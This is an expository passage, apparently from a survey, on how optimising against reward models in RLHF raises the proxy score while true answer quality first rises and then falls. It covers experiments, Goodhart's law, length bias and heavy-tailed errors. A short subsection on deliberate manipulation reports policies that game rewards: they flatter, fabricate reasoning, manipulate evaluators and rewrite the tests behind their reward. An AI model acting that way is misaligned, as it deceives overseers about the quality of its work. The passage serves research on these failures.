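In the creative writing experiments, doubling the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the rating to 1,645, about as much as moving from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter judge. But a larger judge costs more money only during training, while a larger policy makes every later answer more expensive. A larger policy may also need closer monitoring during training, because it can peak sooner. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best quality at around step 130 and the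 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320.

The evidence for this order comes mainly from reasoning tasks, where quality is easy to measure. None of these studies varied all the options together for a general assistant and had people judge the results. The figures may not transfer even between reasoning tasks, because the best number of answers depended on the model and the difficulty of the problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found predictable curves in two video games, but argues that such laws need not exist for every reinforcement learning task.

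## How far can a reward model be optimised before answers get worse?

Researchers can't tell from a rising proxy reward alone that training has gone too far, so they need a second score to compare it with. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got one by splitting the preference data for Anthropic's early assistant in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second only to check the results.

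The policies ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the scores from the reward model used in training and the checking model agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the checking model giving the lower score. In one run, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

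This test probably understates the problem. Both reward models learned from the same labellers' judgements of similar answers, so they may share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting, where performance on the same measure drops on new data, from over-optimisation, where the measure was imperfect from the start. Comparing reward models trained on two halves of one dataset mainly detects overfitting.

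Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare answers from successive stages of training, which is slower and more expensive. The workers saw a significant improvement, but not of the size the reward model had predicted.

The best point to stop optimising can also differ between kinds of request. Earlier in the project, the policy's scores on harmful requests had reached the top of the range in the preference data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still well inside that range. Many policies from this period recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness in the same run.

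### Why reward follows the square root of divergence

For much of training, the reward in these experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. Moving 0.1 of the probability to the higher-scoring answer raises the average reward by 0.1 and the divergence by 0.020 nats. Moving 0.2 doubles the gain in reward to 0.2 but raises the divergence about four times as much, by 0.082 nats.

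The same reasoning applies to any small change in the policy. Divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference policy, so it grows with the square of a small change. The reward grows in proportion to the change because the reference policy was not trained to maximise it. Bai and colleagues suggested that most of their training stayed within the range where this approximation holds.

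Aouad and colleagues later proved that a square root is also the best anyone can do, at least in a simplified model where the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a policy with an average divergence of K nats can gain no more than

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). A policy with 2 nats to spend can therefore gain at most 2σ, and one with 8 nats at most 4σ. This ceiling applies even with a perfect reward model, so diminishing returns to divergence are not in themselves a sign of over-optimisation. A fall in gold reward is.

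### Measuring the fall

Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues. They used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold standard and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate its preferences. The policy in most experiments was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers.

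The experiment had four steps:

1. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always won, however small the margin.
2. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing.
3. They optimised against the proxy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.
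4. They measured the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the data and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a controls the rise and b controls the loss that eventually exceeds it.

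Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed this but made the predictions substantially worse at high divergence. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so the gap between the proxy and actual rewards is harder to predict than the actual reward.

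The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the lower part of each run and checked it against the rest. This is weaker evidence, because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the curve's formula.

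The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on individual prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
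| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The policy had produced the right answer by n = 10, but further sampling replaced it with a wrong one that mentioned a tornado. A developer who checked only a few prompts could easily misjudge the value of n at which average answer quality peaks.

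### Where the curves peak

The formulas make it possible to calculate the best stopping point. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope of ad − bd ln d is

a − b ln d − b,

which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1). Putting this value back into the formula gives a gold reward of b times d.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = exp(1.4), or about 4.06. These values of a and b are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

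| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.98 |
| **4.06** | **16.4** | **1.01** |
| 6 | 36 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 11.02 | 121 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak, so stopping at 9 nats gives up only about 4% of the possible gain, at little more than half the peak's divergence.

A policy that stops at x times the best d keeps a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain, whatever the values of a and b. Stopping at half the best d keeps 85% of the peak gain, stopping at twice the best d keeps 61%, and stopping at 2.72 times the best d keeps none. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for twice the best number of steps therefore loses much more of the gain than training for half the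 best number, so stopping early is safer when the best number is uncertain.

The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small error in estimating a/b from the early part of a run can greatly change the predicted stopping point. If a/b were 10% higher in the example, the best divergence would be about 27 nats instead of 16.

For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the height of the peak, but that is its position.) With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 3, or 9 nats, with a gain of 0.9. Reaching it takes about 22,000 samples per prompt. The gain would disappear at d = 6, or 36 nats, which would take about 10^16 samples. Best-of-n can pass its peak, but with a proxy like this one, the number of samples needed would stop a developer long before all the gain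 was gone, whereas reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results with both methods. In the best-of-n experiments, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every proxy, and b fell as the proxies grew.

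A lower b has a large effect on the peak. In the first example, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the gain there from 1.01 to 1.48. A more robust reward model lets the policy travel much further, but the extra gain is modest compared with the extra distance. (The number of preference comparisons matters too, and the section on data and reward models covers it.)

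Policy size mattered less than the team had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimising each against a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy.

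Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. Even if the rule holds, a developer can't set the same number of training steps for every size. In their 2022 experiment, the larger policy diverged slightly less in a given number of steps. In *GOPO* (2026), which compares training algorithms on Qwen3 models, the policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached the same divergence as the 1.7-billion-parameter one in about half as many steps. Similarly, in the creative writing experiments of Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, the larger policy reached its best quality much earlier than the smaller one.

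### Why equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation

Answer quality peaks at a much higher divergence with PPO than with best-of-n, so no single limit, such as 10 nats, suits every method.

Part of the difference comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference policy ends its answers with one of ten equally likely closing phrases, and training makes the policy always use the same one. This alone adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of divergence, even if the choice of phrase has no effect on the reward. The total for best-of-16 is only about 1.8 nats. Small shifts also accumulate over a long answer: a policy that diverges by 0.05 nats at each token has diverged by 15 nats after 300 tokens.

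Best-of-n gains nearly as much reward as is possible for a given divergence from the original model. It changes an answer's probability based only on the answer's rank, and it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. With a perfect reward model and normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 would gain an average of 3.24 standard deviations at a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. Aouad and colleagues proved a ceiling of 3.44 for that divergence.

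In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs chosen by one reward model, and measured the gain with another. They then calculated how much the ideal policy for the first reward model would have gained at the same divergence. The trained model gained 0.021 and the ideal policy 0.042, so one policy can gain twice as much as another at the same divergence from the same starting point. The result may not carry over to long training runs, because the average divergence was only 0.04 nats and they estimated both gains by reweighting 32 fixed answers to each prompt.

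Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing PPO with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher.

Divergence is still useful for comparing runs of a single method. A developer who knows the divergence at which answer quality peaked in one PPO run can use it as a guide for the next, as long as the reward model and training settings stay much the same.

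### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

Experiments of this kind still commonly use a "gold" reward model instead of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the same design with newer models. But a gold model can give high scores to answers with mistakes that people would notice.

In the riddle example, the gold model scored the wrong answer (pothole) at 0.55 and the right answer (sponge) at 0.48, so a policy that learned to give such wrong answers would appear to be getting better. The gold model and the proxies may have shared many faults, because they had the same architecture and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues list this kind of correlation as a reason their results might not transfer. Shared faults would make the peak appear later and higher than it would to human judges.

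Human labels can also fail to reflect what labellers intend. Labellers may choose an answer that only looks right, and a policy that learns to produce such answers would then score well even when judged by human labels. The gold model can't reveal this problem because it learned from such labels.

The values of a and b from these experiments therefore shouldn't be used to set a limit for a real assistant. The general shape is more likely to transfer, and there is some evidence from human ratings about the first part of it. Choi and colleagues considered the ideal policies for the KL-penalised objective and derived the gain in human-rated quality when the divergence, K, is small:

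gain ≈ A√K + BK, where A = √2 × ρ × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, and σ is the standard deviation of those ratings. The first term is the ceiling σ√(2K) multiplied by ρ, so a proxy that correlates at 0.5 with the human ratings initially gives half the best possible gain. B depends on how the ratings of answers with extreme proxy scores compare with the average. When B is negative, the formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve from 2022, with A in place of a and −B in place of b.

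The team estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items in each of several datasets, then predicted the gains on the rest. Including B reduced the average error by 34% for human ratings of summaries, 26% for translations and 6% for stories, though the reduction for stories could be due to chance. These tests stopped at 0.1 nats, below the 0.19 nats reached by best-of-2. They support the formula for the early rise but can't show where human-rated quality would peak.

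### What later experiments found

Researchers have since reproduced the rise and fall with open models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 and 160 million, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained with PPO. A small amount of over-optimisation remained even after four rounds of collecting new comparisons and retraining. The policy was very small by current standards, a choice they justified partly by Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, which came from only two models.

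The same pattern can also appear when answers are scored against written criteria instead of by a reward model trained on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used such criteria to score medical answers, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy rose to 72%.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n half of the 2022 experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They mainly studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained no policies, so their work doesn't test the formula for reinforcement learning. It also still relies on a synthetic gold standard rather than human labels.

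The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. *RePO* (2025) describes a preference-training method with no reference policy, and therefore no divergence to measure. It replaces d with the difference in reward between chosen and rejected answers, and the formula still fitted GPT-4's win rates well. The formula may therefore simply be a convenient way to describe a curve that rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO results call for the same caution, because a quadratic fitted them about as well.

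Theory also allows other shapes. The result of best-of-n depends only on how gold reward varies with proxy rank. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy's ranking. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. Raising n moves the weight towards the highest percentiles. If Q rises all the way to the top, so does V, and more sampling never hurts. The proxy can still be inaccurate, as long as higher-scoring answers are better on average.

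Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. Their claim that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose answers are good if the reward model ranks them between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 45% of the time at n = 1, 76% at n = 4, 10% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more careful result: V, the expected true reward as optimisation increases, can turn no more often than Q, the true reward as a function of the reward model's ranking.

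The evidence from best-of-n at ordinary values of n is more encouraging than Lambert's view that over-optimisation is "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. Gui and colleagues used checked correctness as the gold reward, which avoids the weaknesses of a synthetic gold model. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the eighth of answers with the highest reward-model scores were correct at least as often as answers overall. The six exceptions all came from a set of Python programming problems.

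Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall: accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, extra sampling reduced accuracy from the start. By n = 32, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model does not always prevent the problem.

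The same team tested four reward models on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each. When the models scored the question and answer together, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically clear fall. When one model scored the answers without the questions, however, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6 points.

These tests cover much less optimisation than the 2022 experiment. Best-of-32 uses about 2.5 nats and best-of-256 about 4.5, compared with 10 for best-of-60,000. They also can't rule out that answers would get worse with more optimisation. At n = 1,000, the result depends mainly on the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers, and a set of 32 answers has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

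## Why does a higher score come to mean a worse answer?

How much a reward model's mistakes harm the policy depends on which answers it overrates, because training makes those answers more common. A reward model can therefore make many mistakes without making the policy worse. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four forms of Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from the difference between the proxy and the goal, and *extremal* Goodhart from a change in their relationship at extreme values. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal because the proxy doesn't cause the goal, and *adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy.

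### Selecting on noise

Suppose the proxy reward is an answer's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. The error varies from answer to answer, but a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time. A high score partly reflects a good answer and partly an error that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.

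If quality Q and error Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the average quality of answers with score s is

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 points above average is therefore only 1 point better on average, and the other point comes from error. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 produces an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises these to 4.58 and 2.29.

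The shortfall grows, but quality never falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. A developer who expects a gain of 4.58 gets only 2.29, but still benefits from more sampling. Gao and colleagues also proved that the formula holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range rather than normally distributed. Since their gold reward did fall, they concluded that their reward models must have had some other kind of error.

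*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. In the equal-variance example, halving every score gives the right prediction. But this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate of the answer's quality and still chooses the same answer. Discounting changes the choice only if the reward model's scores are noisier for some answers than for others.

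Even in this harmless case, the score becomes less informative among the best-scoring answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when quality and error are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality within the top-scoring fraction slowly approaches zero as that fraction shrinks. Average quality keeps rising as this happens, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination benign. A weak correlation among the top answers therefore does not prove over-optimisation.

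### Leaving the training data behind

Suppose the answers in a preference dataset are 50 to 300 words long and are worth one point per 100 words. A reward model that learns this pattern scores every answer in its data correctly. Suppose also that quality keeps rising at this rate up to 400 words, then falls by one point for every further 100. The reward model will give a 700-word answer 7 points when it is worth only 1. If a policy starts at 200 words and keeps lengthening its answers, their quality will rise from 2 points to 4 and then fall, while their score rises throughout.

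This is extremal Goodhart. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the fault, because those answers are also under 300 words. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

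*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on a fixed reward model's error: a constant plus a term proportional to how far the policy's answers have shifted. This bound shows only that the error could grow with distance. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy may move far while the scores stay accurate, or move only slightly but concentrate on a scoring fault near its starting point. Best-of-n selects only from answers that the reference policy already writes, if rarely, so leaving the training distribution can simply mean making rare answers common.

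### Length, formatting and agreement

Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. The policy can then raise its score by padding answers without adding information. This is causal Goodhart, and it can happen at ordinary lengths, such as when the policy pads a 100-word answer to 200 words. Gao and colleagues expect the effect to resemble that of noise, with the score rising more than quality does. Padding could also lower quality if it buries the useful part of an answer.

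*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that, surprisingly, PPO's reward gains came mostly from longer answers. It was difficult to raise the reward with PPO without lengthening the answers, and the study traced this to the reward models, whose scores correlated strongly with length.

Later reward models also tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports four rank correlations between score and length, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47, where 1 would mean a longer answer always scored higher. The two lowest, 0.27 and 0.30, came from models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias.

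An experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) suggests that many of the extra words are useless, which a correlation alone can't show. Standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that adjusted the reward for length averaged only 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, and its gains were comparable to standard GRPO's or better.

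Some length is useful, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods made the models less accurate overall at predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Lambert observes in *Lecture 9* that average users prefer longer, more complete answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. He also considers length the easiest surface feature to over-optimise.

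*Reward Bias Substitution* also lists biases towards overconfidence, agreement with the user, particular openings and styles, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Huang and colleagues add markdown formatting and emojis. To test whether people share these preferences, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often reward models and people preferred answers altered to add a particular feature. The mismatch was greatest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%. Length and flattery also produced substantial mismatches. So reward models' preference for lists may mostly reflect human taste, unlike their preference for jargon.

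Wahi describes a system that used a language model as a judge. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

### Deliberate manipulation

Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect their policies, which had at most 6 billion parameters, to be capable of this, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for policies that were.

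Training can produce flattery by making flattering answers more common whenever they score well, and this doesn't require the policy to have any knowledge of the reward model. High-scoring bad answers are therefore not in themselves evidence of manipulation. Better evidence would be a policy that changed its answers to suit whichever evaluator it expected.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression in reward hacking as policies become more capable. They first exploit surface features such as length, then take shortcuts such as fabricating reasoning, then manipulate the evaluator, and finally tamper with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that determine the reward. An agent with tools may have access to the scoring code, unlike a policy that only writes text for a reward model to score. Lambert notes that reward hacking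 in current training on verifiable and agentic tasks includes exploiting graders and test software.

### What the coefficients of the gold curve mean

The fitted gold-reward curves from the previous section are d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, gold reward would be a fixed fraction of proxy reward, so it would also rise in a straight line, with a lower slope a and with b equal to zero. If quality and noise had equal variances, for example, a would be half the proxy's slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart, though causal Goodhart would have a similar effect on a. They expect b to come mostly from extremal Goodhart.

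The coefficient b fell smoothly as reward models grew, which supports this interpretation if larger models extrapolate better. But the team didn't vary one kind of error at a time. They also found that a straight line fitted the proxy reward poorly, so there is no single slope to compare with a.

A further difficulty with the reinforcement learning formula is that changing the unit of divergence mixes its two coefficients. Measuring divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies every d by about 1.2. In the best-of-n formula, this only rescales a and b separately. In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm turns the factor of 1.2 into a constant term, which adds a fraction of b to a. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the change of unit raises the ratio a/b from 2.40 to 2.58. In reinforcement learning, a therefore can't be a pure measure of noise, and interpreting it that way is safer for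 best-of-n.

### When errors have heavy tails

Independent errors can make answer quality rise and then fall if very large errors are common enough. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, worth 1 point, and half are bad, worth 0. The reward model scores each answer at its worth plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold t. A good answer passes if its error exceeds t − 1, and a bad one if its error exceeds t. The percentages below are the share of kept answers that are good.

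| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds z with probability 1/z³ for z of at least 1. A good answer gets one extra point for quality, so it needs an error of only 9 to score 10. Normal errors above 9 are so much more common than those above 10 that nearly every answer scoring above 10 is good. But power-law errors above 99 are only slightly more common than those above 100, so the extra point hardly matters at a cutoff of 100, and the answers that pass are about as good as answers chosen at random.

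El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. They found the same plateau when errors were exponential, and the same rise and return to the starting level when they followed a power law. When quality had a heavier tail than the error, a very high score remained a reliable sign of a good answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this idea to the KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx) with k > 0. They proved that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

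To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to p = c/t, keeping the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Those answers score at least t, so they raise the average reward by about c or more. If their original probability was q, the divergence is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table applies this to the power-law and exponential reward distributions above, with c = 10, which gives a gain of at least 10 points.

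| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the power-law policy behaves almost exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 times it produces an extremely high-scoring answer. If quality is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change average quality. Even a large β doesn't help, because there is almost no divergence to penalise.

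The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL-penalised run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case quality might improve. They are more worried about runs that cap the divergence. They argue, but don't prove, that once the reward in such a run is already large, making rare errors more extreme could raise it more than maintaining quality would. A low enough upper limit on the reward would rule out the problem.

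Tests of real reward models have mostly found light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

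They then used an automated search to find text that Starling would score highly. The best result was about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average but was extraordinarily improbable. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own figures multiply out to 0.019.)

This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and neither reward model is recent. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't guarantee, that the errors are light-tailed.

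### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. These conditions therefore can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

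They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but still limit what selection can achieve. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers within 1 point of average, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. An answer whose true quality is above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. A middling answer gets an error above 5 about once in 160. Nearly all the answers that score above 5 are therefore middling. Raising the threshold further favours the better ones among them, which need a smaller error to pass, but average quality only approaches 1, however high the scores. (The paper gives the limit as zero, the starting level, but its own assumptions lead to 1.)

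Quality can fall below its starting level if the largest positive errors occur on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error's tail gets heavier as answers get worse. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but average quality falls without limit as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which quality falls to its minimum.

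Dependence doesn't always produce a peak. When quality and error are jointly normal, average quality changes at a constant rate as the score rises:

(Var(Q) + Cov(Q, Z)) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(Q, Z)).

If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, this comes to −0.5/2, or −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point from the start. If the covariance were zero, the rate would be +0.2 and quality would always rise with the score. Quality can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score changes as the score increases, as in the length example, where the reward model was right up to 400 words and wrong afterwards.

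### When more optimisation does no harm

Wahi gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n chooses the best of the n samples. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order of the answers.

When the ranking is imperfect, the best-of-n curve rises from n = 1 to n = 2 if quality and percentile rank are positively correlated over the whole range of answers. At very large n, whether it rises or falls depends only on the trend in quality among the highest-scoring answers. If the curve changes direction no more often than these two conditions require, they determine which of the four shapes from the previous section it takes.

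| Quality over the whole ranking | Quality among the very top answers | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to rise with score | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Tends to rise with score | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Tends to fall with score | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Tends to fall with score | Falls | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues instead use the trend among the *lowest*-scoring answers to predict whether quality will rise or fall at first. This can mislead a developer who starts from a single random answer, which could come from anywhere in the ranking. If quality dips slightly within the bottom 1% and rises everywhere else, their condition predicts an initial decline, even though choosing the higher-scoring of two answers improves quality.

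In one of their experiments, the proxy matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Quality rose and then fell, even when the reversal affected only the top 5%. Best-of-2 picks an answer from that group about 10% of the time, best-of-20 about 64%, and best-of-50 about 92%. A reward model can therefore score 95% of answers correctly and still choose badly once the developer samples enough of them.

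## How much do more preference data and better reward models help?

The obvious way to correct a reward model's mistakes is to train it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested this in their 2022 experiment, with a gold reward model supplying the labels. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, and optimising against them gained little gold reward. Above that threshold every proxy improved with more data, the gold reward rose further, and over-optimisation did less damage. Larger proxies generally improved faster once past the threshold, but they didn't reach it much sooner. (The team notes that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this last finding.)

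Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the original comparisons instead of one left it unchanged.

The team found no clean law relating the coefficients a and b of the gold-reward curve to the number of comparisons, although both had changed smoothly as the proxy grew. It also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss comes from a larger model or more data. If that holds, a developer can use whichever method of reducing the loss is cheaper.

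Bai and colleagues had fitted a formula for accuracy at predicting held-out choices, using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, ten times the data adds about 3.5 percentage points and ten times the parameters about 1.6. The pattern didn't carry over to comparisons of summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

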